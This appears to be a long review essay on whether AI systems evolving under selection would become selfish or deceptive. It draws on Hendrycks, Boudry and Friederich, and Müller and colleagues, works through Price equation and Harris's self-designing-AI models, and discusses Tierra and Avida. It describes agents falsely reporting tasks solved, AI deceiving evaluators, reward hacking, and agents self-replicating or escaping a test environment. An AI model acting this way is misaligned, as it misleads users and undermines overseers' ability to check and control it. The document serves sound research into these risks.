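# Controlled simulation as a test of predictions about evolved AI behaviour

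## Why predictions about evolved AI have no historical record to check them

Some researchers predict that AI systems will evolve as animals and plants did, and that this will make them selfish, deceptive or hard to control. In the process they describe, people or programs copy some AI systems in a population more often than others, the copies differ slightly from the originals, and the typical system changes over many rounds of copying. Nobody has yet watched this happen to capable AI outside human control, so researchers test the prediction in simulation. They let a population of small programs, simulated robots or language models reproduce with variation under rules they set, and record what evolves.

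The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), trace this idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The present argument is more exact than Butler's because it starts from a definition of natural selection that does not refer to living things.

### Selection among copied prompts

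The definition of selection comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin, who listed three conditions in 1970: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). When all three hold, some variants leave more copies than others, and the resulting change in the population's make-up is called selection.

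Suppose a company runs 100 customer-service agents. Each agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and each has a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. Half of the prompts instruct the agent to admit when it cannot solve a problem, and the other half instruct it to report every problem as solved. Once a week, a script replaces the old prompts with 100 new copies, made roughly in proportion to how many cases each prompt's agent marked as solved. A prompt's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves in a given environment. If the first kind of prompt leaves 0.9 copies a week on average and the second kind leaves 1.1, the ratio of the second kind to the first grows by a factor of 1.1/0.9 every week. After ten weeks the ratio is about 7.4 to 1, and about 88 of the 100 agents report success whether or not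 they solved the problem, though nobody at the company wanted this.

The effect depends on all of the conditions. If all 100 prompts were identical, there would be no differences to select. If the script wrote every new prompt without using the old ones, the boastful prompt's success would not influence later prompts. The environment matters just as much. If a clerk phoned the customers and the script counted only the cases they confirmed, the ranking of the two fitness figures could easily reverse, even with the same prompts and the same model.

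Chance changes populations too. Suppose the two prompts have equal fitness and the company has only ten agents, five of each kind. If the script draws ten new prompts at random from the old ones, the boastful kind will number seven or more about one time in six. This is drift, a change in a population's make-up caused by luck in which prompts get copied. With 100 agents, a rise from 50 boastful agents to 70 or more in one week would happen less than once in ten thousand draws. A rise in boastful agents is therefore weak evidence of selection when the population is small.

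### The argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave the prediction the form that later writers attack or defend. Dan Hendrycks works on AI safety at the Center for AI Safety, and his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in limited situations, and AI development is not one of them.
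2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition and selfish behaviour weaken human safety measures.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" behaviour here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often in ways that harm others. The term implies no motive. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. Such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths, by one estimate that Hendrycks cites. Cuckoos leave their eggs in other birds' nests. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear from the lion population, and Hendrycks expects scruples in AI agents to disappear too.

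Hendrycks supports the premise about AI development by going through Lewontin's conditions. Many developers will build many agents and users will adapt them to different jobs, which gives variation. He reads heredity loosely, requiring only that a new system resemble an earlier one, whether because someone copied it, imitated it or reused its architecture and training data. Fitness differs because companies adopt the agents that work best for them. One trait he expects to spread is merely appearing useful to the user, as with the boastful prompt. His central mechanism is the loosening of rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can do, plus a few profitable things that the law-abiding agent can't. One careful developer does not solve the problem, because the agents of less careful developers will outcompete the careful developer's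 agents. Hendrycks allows that global coordination could stop the competition and therefore the selection.

The virologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry made a more conditional case in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They discuss "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that no human controls. They argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. This claim rests partly on decades of experiments with self-copying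 programs, such as Tierra, a simulated world in which pieces of code compete for memory and processor time. They claim that current methods are pushing AI towards the ecosystem scenario, but not that it is already there.

### Where the two sides part

Boudry and Friederich accept much of this. They agree that if AI systems competed for survival and resources over many generations with nobody in charge, they would likely develop drives for self-preservation and dominance. Both camps therefore share the premise that blind selection breeds selfishness. This empirical premise deserves more suspicion than it gets, because the evidence for it comes from animals and from programs far simpler than a language model. There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed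 behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone.

It is disputed whether a forecast about traits follows from Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich object that the conditions are minimal and that dog breeding meets them too. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of "Darwinian spaces", which places each evolving population on several scales, including how faithful the copying is, whether small changes in a trait make small or abrupt changes in fitness, and whether success depends on the individual's own features or on luck. A population can be a textbook case of Darwinian evolution or a marginal one, as slime moulds and human empires are. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the textbook case. Companies borrow ideas across lineages, so lines of descent merge as well as branch. Engineers redesign systems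 in leaps and, most importantly, people with some foresight decide what to keep. On their reading, Hendrycks establishes selection in the wide sense and then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection.

This point is logically sound, and Hendrycks invites it by saying in his appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. But we don't know how much human direction it takes to keep selfishness from spreading. Someone would have to measure that, and neither side offers a figure.

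Boudry and Friederich argue mainly from domestication. Biologists commonly count an animal as domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI systems have met that criterion so far, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, just as wolves do, but breeders made them meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated does not mean safe, since breeders also made fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. The disputed premise is that people will select against selfish traits even while they compete with one another.

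Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, doubt that selection will consistently favour docile AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy and modify the model. A firm may select for docility, but a platform that later adapts the model may select for engagement or skill at evading filters, and an adversary may select for offensive capability. Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding, even with many breeders. Medieval farmers had no central plan either, and when buyers want many different things, a single dominance-seeking type of AI becomes less likely. His reply answers the fear of one uniform type better than the fear of a trait that almost every selector would favour. For example, a prompt that gets its own failures marked as successes will spread among both tax advisers and joke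 writers unless somebody checks.

Boudry summarised his case in a letter to PNAS, which published a response in July 2026. In that response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that human control can fail even in a breeder scenario, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks will indeed get through a trial of 1,000 tasks without failing about 90 percent of the time. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders selected dogs on outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dog with a rare vicious streak harms the people near it, and Müller and colleagues are concerned with far larger failures. Experiments are needed to find out how often a selector misses a hidden fault and whether selection then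 makes the fault more common.

An AI agent might understand what its selectors want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so its scheming cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is right about schemers, but it does not apply to the boastful prompt, which spreads without any intent to deceive. Boudry himself accepts that blind evolution can produce effective deception without intention. In his later essay, he ties real deception to a feedback loop in which the deceiver's future copies depend on the deceit, and he denies that a deployed language model is in such a loop. Whether it is depends on how people choose which models and prompts to copy, which can be checked by observation.

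Müller and colleagues also hold that selecting AI for ability will erode human control over it. Farmers chose cattle and maize for traits that don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and humans can control other species because of their greater cognitive capacity. Boudry points out that chess programs improved for decades and surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This example shows that ability can increase without a loss of control, but it is weak evidence about agents that write code and handle money, because chess programs cannot act outside the game.

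Müller and colleagues see a step towards the ecosystem scenario in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and a program keeps the promising versions. Boudry observes that human-made tests of programming skill still determine which versions reproduce. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. A reader of Boudry's answer brought up the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident shows that agents can get out of human control, but it would count as evidence about selection only if the escaped agents left copies that varied and spread unequally over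 generations. Simulations cannot show how soon that could happen. Finding out requires monitoring real systems, and *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria for doing so.

Selfishness may also be the wrong thing to look for. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) follows Boudry and Friederich in holding that people select AI for usefulness, and concludes that this is likely to produce sycophantic systems, which flatter their users and confirm unhealthy or unrealistic beliefs. A system that spreads because it tells users what they want to hear is very close to Hendrycks's system that merely appears useful, although the paper's conclusion reads as a rebuttal of him. The two accounts differ over what happens when the behaviour that helps a system spread no longer serves its users' interests. An experiment that scored "selfishness"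 as one number would not detect this difference.

Experiments cannot settle some parts of the dispute, such as whether breeding should be called "natural selection" and how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against grave harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology, and that it has done damage in the cases of nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

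### How biologists check such claims

Hendrycks defends forecasting by pointing out that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, but those people had centuries of recorded eclipses to work from. Evolutionary biologists also have records, of three main kinds.

Fossils give a dated sequence of changes, such as the shrinking of the side toes in the ancestors of horses over tens of millions of years. Behaviour seldom fossilises, so to study a trait like deception biologists compare living lineages. Cuckoos, cowbirds and honeyguides independently evolved the habit of laying eggs in other birds' nests. Biologists can treat each origin as a separate trial and look for what those lineages had in common beforehand that their relatives that raise their own young lacked. Living populations allow the most direct check. Peter and Rosemary Grant measured finches on a Galápagos island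 before and after a drought in 1977. More of the birds with deep beaks survived because they could crack the large, hard seeds that were left, and the next generation had deeper beaks. Bacteria exposed to antibiotics provide the same kind of evidence within days.

Each of these methods fails for evolved AI. Developers keep old models, code and prompts, and this archive is in better condition than most fossils. But it documents a few years of design under human control, while the prediction concerns many generations with little or no human control. Comparing lineages requires them to be separate, and AI companies train on overlapping text, hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods, as Boudry and Friederich emphasise for their own purposes. If five companies' models all flatter their users, the behaviour may have arisen in one company's models and spread to the other four.

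No known population of AI systems reproduces in the open with heritable variation. Müller and colleagues agree with Boudry that self-replicating agents should stay out of the wild, so field data would come only from the kind of accident they want to prevent.

The fossil record of animals, even where it is complete, is only a loose guide to how AI might evolve, because nothing in it evolved the way self-designing AI would. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, notes that DNA mutations are random and roughly reversible, while AI systems that design their own successors would change them in strongly directed ways.

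### Dogs, airlines and computer viruses

What remains is analogy, and the participants use three in particular.

Domestic animals are the best match for a breeder scenario. They show that people can steer a population for thousands of years towards traits that would be useless in the wild, without understanding the mechanism. Breeding can also have unintended effects. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Control can also be partial. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often call their domestication incomplete. But domestic animals offer no evidence on the point that most worries Müller and colleagues, because no breeder has ever bred a species to near-human intelligence.

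Competing firms come closer to the conditions in which developers build AI. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competition need not erode safety. Passengers prefer safe airlines, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects those standards can go bankrupt, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security and led to costly settlements. Hendrycks accepts that some technologies grew safer under competition. But failures in aviation and nuclear power are public and terrible. Tobacco companies competed for decades by making cigarettes more appealing and addictive. These cases suggest that markets select for the safety that buyers and regulators can see, so the argument again depends on how well anyone can inspect an AI system. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to make safe than aircraft or reactors because it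 has a much wider range of uses, its failure modes are less well understood, and its makers cannot read its inner workings.

Boudry compares AI outside human control to computer viruses and worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without their owners' consent. He calls viruses the closest analogue to feral AI and finds them reassuring, because attackers and defenders have adapted to each other for decades and no virus has caused a true catastrophe. But his earlier paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves without any source of variation. Some viruses do alter their code, but people wrote them to do so, and people also made most of the improvements from one generation of malware to the next. We can therefore learn something from the history of viruses about how well defenders contain programs that copy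 themselves, but almost nothing about how selection would shape such programs if they could vary and pass on their variations.

Each analogy lacks the feature that the prediction is about. Dog breeders were always cleverer than their dogs, firms have managers, and computer viruses hardly evolve.

### What a simulation would have to supply

A controlled simulation has to be built to supply what biologists get from nature. It needs a population that can be shown to meet Lewontin's conditions, with a complete record of each individual's parent and what changed in the copying. This record takes the place of the missing fossil sequence, and a computer can keep it without gaps.

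A simulation needs to be repeated, because one population of 100 agents that turns boastful is only an anecdote. Fifty populations that start alike and run separately provide the independent lineages that real AI development does not, and it is stronger evidence if most of them turn boastful. The experimenter also needs a neutral control, a run with copying and variation in which the script picks parents at random. The control reveals drift and mutation bias, which is the tendency of the copying process to push traits in one direction whatever selection favours. For example, if a language model rewrites the prompts at each copying and tends to add cheerful claims of success, the population will turn boastful without any selection.

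For the results to bear on the disagreement between Hendrycks, Boudry and the PNAS paper, the experimenter must also be able to vary who selects and what the selector sees, while holding the rest fixed. In one set of runs, the clerk would phone every customer. In a second, the clerk would phone one in twenty, and in a third, selection would depend only on the count of closed cases. In the last, there would be no selector beyond competition for processor time. The experimenter could then see whether deception becomes common, and under which conditions. Deception must be measured separately from the score that decides which agents reproduce, here by comparing what each agent claimed with what it had done.

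Controlled simulations are easiest to run with tiny programs, which can go through thousands of generations overnight. Language-model agents are closer to the systems the prediction is about, but each generation takes more computation, so experimenters can run fewer generations and fewer repeats.

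## What the mathematics of selection predicts before any run

Hendrycks and his critics argue in words, and a verbal argument can rest on an assumption nobody has noticed. A theorist can write the assumptions down and work out what follows from them before anyone runs a simulation. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) compares this work to experiment. A proof tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but data are needed to test whether those premises hold in nature.

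Taylor used a simple model to show that staying close to where they were born does not by itself favour altruism among animals. Biologists had long assumed that it would, because an animal's neighbours would be its relatives. But relatives living side by side also compete with one another, and in the model this competition exactly cancels the benefit. Taylor found the mistake without observing any animals, but only observation can establish which species live the way the model assumes. Likewise, a proof can show that deception spreads among AI agents if deceptive agents leave more offspring and the offspring inherit the trait, but it can't show how large that advantage is or how reliable the inheritance is.

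### The Price equation

George Price derived an equation that splits any change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a remainder. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) derives it using only averages.

Let z be an agent's value for the trait of interest. For deception, z is 1 if the agent deceives and 0 if it does not, so the average of z across the population is the share of deceptive agents. Let w be the agent's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so w averages 1. Let Δz be the average z of the agent's offspring minus the agent's own z.

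An agent with a w of 2 counts double in the next generation. The next generation's average trait is therefore the average of w × (z + Δz) over all the parents. Subtracting the old average gives the change, where E stands for an average over parents:

change in average z = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz)

Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the same as E(wz) − E(w)E(z). That is the definition of the covariance of w and z, which is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. So:

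change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

In the Price equation, Cov(w, z) is the selection term and E(wΔz) is the transmission term. The transmission term is zero when offspring match their parents. It gives more weight to parents with many offspring, because their copying errors affect more of the next generation. Biologists can derive Hamilton's rule, a condition for altruism to evolve, from the same equation.

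The equation holds for every population because it follows from definitions alone, so some biologists consider it empty. Gardner reports that they compare it to footballers explaining that they will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team. He agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself but values it as a general definition of selection. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. The selection term does combine the two. It equals the trait's fitness advantage multiplied by its variance, so the same advantage produces a larger change in a mixed population than in one where nearly all agents are alike.

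Anyone who uses the equation must also decide what counts as an individual. In his case against selfish AI, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face survival pressures. If Drexler is right, a trait of deployed agents may have no covariance with fitness, because the agents are not what reproduces. In a simulation, the experimenter decides this by writing the copying rule.

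### A population that is one-fifth deceptive

Suppose 20 percent of agents are deceptive and leave 1.5 copies each on average, while the other 80 percent are honest and leave 1.0. The average is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1 copies. The relative fitness of a deceptive agent is then 1.5/1.1, or about 1.364. If offspring always match their parents, the deceptive share in the next generation is 0.2 × 1.364, or 27.3 percent. The selection term is the increase from 20 percent, which is 7.3 percentage points.

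Some offspring of deceptive parents might be honest, for example because the language model that rewrites the prompts tends to remove false claims. The selection term stays the same, because the parents have the same traits and numbers of offspring as before. If 10 percent of deceptive parents' offspring are honest, the transmission term is 0.2 × 1.364 × (−0.1), or −2.7 points, and the deceptive share still rises. At 30 percent, the transmission term outweighs the selection term and the share falls.

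| Deceptive parents' offspring that are honest | Selection term (points) | Transmission term (points) | Deceptive share after one generation | Deceptive share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +7.27 | 0 | 27.3% | 100% |
| 10% | +7.27 | −2.73 | 24.5% | 70% |
| 30% | +7.27 | −8.18 | 19.1% | 10% |

The long-run figures come from repeating the calculation with the same fitnesses and copying errors. This works because there are only two types. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains that the average then determines the whole make-up of the population, but that with more types a modeller needs further assumptions to go beyond one generation. If 30 percent of deceivers' offspring switch to honesty, the deceptive share settles at 10 percent, where deception's advantage in copying exactly balances its loss in transmission. The share falls to zero only if a third or more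 of those offspring switch.

Lasting mixtures also appear in experiments. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users copied more successful users' choice of model and instructions, with some mutation. No single type took over, and the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix.

The example also shows that a rise in the deceptive share need not mean selection favoured deception. Suppose deceptive and honest agents leave equally many copies, and 5 percent of honest parents' offspring turn out deceptive. The deceptive share rises from 20 to 24 percent without selection, almost the same rise as with selection and 10 percent switching. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know each agent's parent or use a neutral control to measure how copying changes the share without selection.

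Even then, the two terms can be defined in more than one way. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* defines the transmission term as a plain average over parents and the selection term as the covariance of fitness with the offspring's trait. In the case with 10 percent switching, selection then contributes 6.5 points and transmission subtracts 2.0, for the same total. A neutral control gives every parent the same expected number of offspring, so it measures this plain average. An experimenter who subtracts the control's result from a run with selection should therefore expect 6.5 points, not the 7.3 in the table.

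Biologists can often treat transmission as a minor effect, because mutations are rare and have no aim. *A modeller's guide for biomedical discovery* recounts how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück compared counts of bacteria with the predictions of rival models, and found that only the model in which mutations arise at random, rather than in response to selection, fitted the data. In AI agents that rewrite themselves, however, variation has a direction and can be large. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, each parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. Such changes could remove deception faster than selection spreads it, or add deception that selection does not favour.

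### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. If offspring match their parents, the change in average fitness is the variance of fitness divided by its average. A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example, the variance is 0.04 and the average is 1.1, so average fitness rises by 0.036, to 1.136. It rises only because the population has become more deceptive, so higher fitness need not improve anything a user would want.

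The guarantee also depends on faithful copying. With 30 percent switching, average fitness drops from 1.1 to 1.095. Fisher's own claim still holds because, as *The Price Equation Program* sets out, it concerns only the part of the change that selection causes and offspring inherit. But a forecast about AI has to cover the total change. Frequent mutation can even let a less fit type displace a fitter one if most of the fitter type's offspring fail.

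### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asked which of these results still hold when each generation designs the next. He begins with one program, which designs successors with certain probabilities. Those successors design their own, and no program ever appears twice, so all the possible histories form an endlessly branching tree. The probabilities depend only on the program and the computer that runs it, and people do not control them.

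People control fitness, which in the model is the amount of computing power they give to a program's descendants. Müller and colleagues would call this a breeder scenario. The model calculates each new generation by multiplying the amount of each program by its fitness and dividing the result among its successors according to the design probabilities. In symbols, y(t+1) = QFy(t), where y lists the amount of each program, F holds the fitnesses and Q holds the design probabilities.

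Fitness does not have to rise in this model. For example, the tree may have a single branch, in which each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is a little worse. The population then contains only one kind of program at any moment, so selection cannot act and fitness can decline to zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero in every generation, and the transmission term accounts for all of the change in fitness.

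A temporary loss can be a step towards something better, though a competent designer would presumably avoid such a decline. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their system for 80 iterations and raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, from 20 to 50 percent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. The system could recover because it kept an archive of earlier agents and gave each some chance of reproducing. When they removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder to reach.

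Harris therefore measures a program's success by its whole line of descent, using the lineage exponent. This is the factor by which the total amount of a program's descendants grows per generation, averaged over the long run. It is calculated by multiplying together the descendants' average fitness in each of s generations, taking the s-th root, and letting s grow without limit.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 0.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's line is four times as large as B's. After nine generations, B's line is larger, and from then on its share approaches 100 percent. A selector who looked only at present fitness would choose A, although B has the higher lineage exponent (1.2, compared with 1 for A).

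A descendant's exponent can equal its ancestor's but never exceed it, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's line. If all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, even if it does well for a while.

Nobody can observe an infinite line of descent, but engineers already use a rough substitute. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, chooses which agents to develop by pooling the test results of all their descendants. Its designers did this because an agent's own score was a poor guide to its potential for improvement. The pooled score covers only the descendants produced so far, so it could miss a line that improves late.

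### When fitness must reach its maximum

Harris then considers whether fitness is guaranteed to rise if every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. This condition prevents a complete collapse, because it keeps the long-run geometric average of fitness at or above η times the highest fitness the tree can reach. But average fitness can still go up and down forever.

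Average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and the programs meet a stricter condition called η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only more locked copies.

Suppose, for example, that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 percent. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation and lose none of their offspring to other kinds. Everything else multiplies by at most 1.9, even unlocked programs with a higher fitness. Those multiply by at most 2, but a tenth of their offspring become locked copies, which leaves at most 1.8. So the fit locked copies take over, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

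One odd consequence for a theory of self-improvement is that almost the entire population ends up as locked copies, which design nothing new. The result also fails if fitness has no upper limit. Harris constructs a case in which average fitness grows without bound while a large share of programs have zero fitness at any given time, because each new fittest program produces so many offspring that the failed ones outnumber all earlier programs.

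Convergence does not guarantee safety either. Harris treats a program's value to people as a random quantity whose average depends on the program's fitness. If that average varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower bound, expected value converges to the average at maximum fitness, which may be good or bad. Without a lower bound, a shrinking minority of catastrophic programs can still outweigh the value of all the others. This closely resembles the worry Müller and colleagues raise about rare failures that pass every test.

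The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine partly meets the locking condition. Old agents stay available unchanged, but when the system selects one, it produces a modified version rather than a copy that breeds true. A developer could add locking by continuing to run saved versions of every program and giving them computing power in proportion to their fitness.

### Rewards for capability and for deception

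The result most relevant to Hendrycks's prediction concerns a program with two independent parts, one that determines its capability and one that determines how it deceives its evaluators. Harris assumes that fitness is the sum of the two parts' contributions, and that a program's skill at deceiving doesn't affect its successors' capability, nor its capability their skill at deceiving. If there is also η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum.

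Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. Only a program with the maximum of both can reach the highest total of 12. Fully capable honest programs have a fitness of 10, so these deceivers outgrow them by a factor of 1.2 in every generation. The size of the reward for deception does not affect the final outcome, but it greatly affects how quickly the population gets there. If deception adds only 0.01 to a fitness of 10, the ratio of deceivers to honest programs takes almost 700 generations to double. An experiment with 80 generations would detect no effect, but that result would not contradict the theorem.

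Much of the result follows directly from the assumptions. Servedio and colleagues distinguish critical assumptions, which are part of the hypothesis under test, from logistical ones, which only make the mathematics manageable. Independence is critical here, although it looks logistical. Suppose instead that an agent has limited effort to divide between capability and deception. Putting it all into capability adds 10 units of fitness, putting it all into deception adds 2, and any mixture adds a proportionate amount. Selection then favours putting all effort into capability, and deception disappears even though it increases fitness. If the figures are reversed, as they might be for tasks that are hard to do and hard to check, selection favours pure deception. So the proof supports Hendrycks where agents can deceive without reducing their other abilities, and whether they can has to be measured.

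Harris proposes to remove the reward for deception by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. He concedes that this would not stop reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. He claims only that selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators.

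Automating the score may help little, since an automatic count already rewarded the false reports from the customer-service agents with boastful prompts. A score would help if it depended on something the agent can change only by doing the work. A human clerk who phones the customers comes closer to that than the automatic count does.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more favourable case for Harris, because automated coding tests determine which agents reproduce. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents it produced. The gains also carried over to another test. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. But a computer can check code far more easily than business advice. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the loop could amplify misalignment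 over the generations if the tests leave out safety.

Deception can become common even when the score doesn't reward it. The selection term is a covariance, so it is positive whenever deceptive agents leave more copies, whatever the reason. If skill at predicting what people expect makes agents better at both their tasks and deceiving, selection for task performance will also increase deception.

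### What the model leaves for experiments

Harris lists what his model leaves out. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do. They do not change how they design successors in response to what other programs are doing. They also cannot merge their code with another line's, although software developers do this all the time.

Simulations can relax several of these assumptions, and some existing systems already do. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the part of an agent that designs changes has access to the whole archive of earlier agents and their results, so the successors it designs can depend on the population. An agent can also rewrite its own procedure for making improvements. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer that helps judge the coding agents evolves along with them, so the standard of fitness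 can change.

Harris's model gives each program a fixed fitness that doesn't depend on its competitors. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the fittest model depended on the conditions of the competition. Groups of language models had to contribute enough to reach a shared target. When selection compared models only within a single group, it favoured the model that contributed least, and at one high level of risk the groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, against 76 percent when the experimenters picked models at random. In populations of more than seven or eight agents, at moderate and high risk, selection favoured a different model. The ranking also changed under weak selection or when the experimenters removed one of the candidates.

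Other assumptions concern quantities that an experimenter can estimate. An experimenter can test independence by having honest and deceptive agents of equal ability each design several hundred successors, then comparing how capable those successors are. Putting the same agents under different selectors and counting their copies gives an estimate of the reward for deception. Recording how often a successor does at least as well as its parent tests the assumption about η, but can refute it more easily than confirm it, because the theorems require a minimum probability that holds for every program in the tree, and an experiment samples only some of them.

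The model also leaves out drift, because it tracks expected amounts as if the population were infinitely large. In a real run, a new variant begins as a single copy. If each copy of a deceptive variant leaves 1.5 copies on average in a large, otherwise honest population, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the variant's line dies out about 42 percent of the time. A single run in which deception fails to spread is therefore poor evidence that selection does not favour it.

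## Self-replicating programs as a laboratory for evolution

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with errors and competes with others for processor time or space. Its fitness depends on how quickly its instructions copy it under the rules of its world. The experimenter has to run the program to measure that fitness, whereas in a mathematical model the theorist decides how many offspring each type leaves. Populations of digital organisms are finite, so drift affects them as it affects animal populations.

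### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best-known early world of this kind, around 1990. Its programs take turns running in a shared block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* equates processor time with energy and memory with space. He ran Tierra on a virtual computer, which exists only as software, partly so that nothing in it could spread like a virus. He also wanted to avoid ordinary machine code, in which almost any random change breaks the program. His own language has only 32 instructions. A program in it jumps from place to place by searching for a matching pattern instead of an exact address, so it can survive small changes in its layout.

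Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. He wrote it for debugging and gave it no ability except to copy itself, according to his description in *The Tierran Ancestor*. Its descendants included parasites, which had lost the copying procedure and used a neighbour's. Hosts immune to the parasites evolved next, and then parasites that got round the immunity. Hyper-parasites later exploited the parasites for their own reproduction and drove them extinct. The programs that remained could reproduce only in groups, and cheats eventually invaded the groups.

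Müller and colleagues base their argument partly on results like these, and a Tierran parasite is selfish in Hendrycks's sense. But Ray points out that the instruction set and the operating system determine which relationships between programs are possible. In Tierra, a program searching for a pattern can find it inside a neighbour and may then run the neighbour's code. Ray did not design a parasite, but this feature of Tierra made parasites possible. To find out how much the feature mattered, an experimenter would have to compare many runs with it and many without.

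### How Avida works

In an interview in *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami called Tierra a proof of concept. He wanted a system for experiments, like the bacteria that the microbiologist Richard Lenski was evolving in his laboratory. In 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* calls it the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

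An organism in Avida has a genome, a circular list of instructions of 26 possible kinds, and a virtual processor that runs them in order unless an instruction makes it jump to another position. The processor has three registers, each holding 32 binary digits, and two stacks for extra storage. Under the standard settings, an organism cannot run its neighbours' code, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot arise.

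Organisms compete for space on a grid, typically of 3,600 cells with one organism in each. When an organism divides, its offspring lands at random in one of the eight adjacent cells or in the parent's own, and whatever occupied that cell dies. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* notes that this random replacement introduces drift. An organism that copies itself quickly can still die early if a neighbour's offspring lands in its cell.

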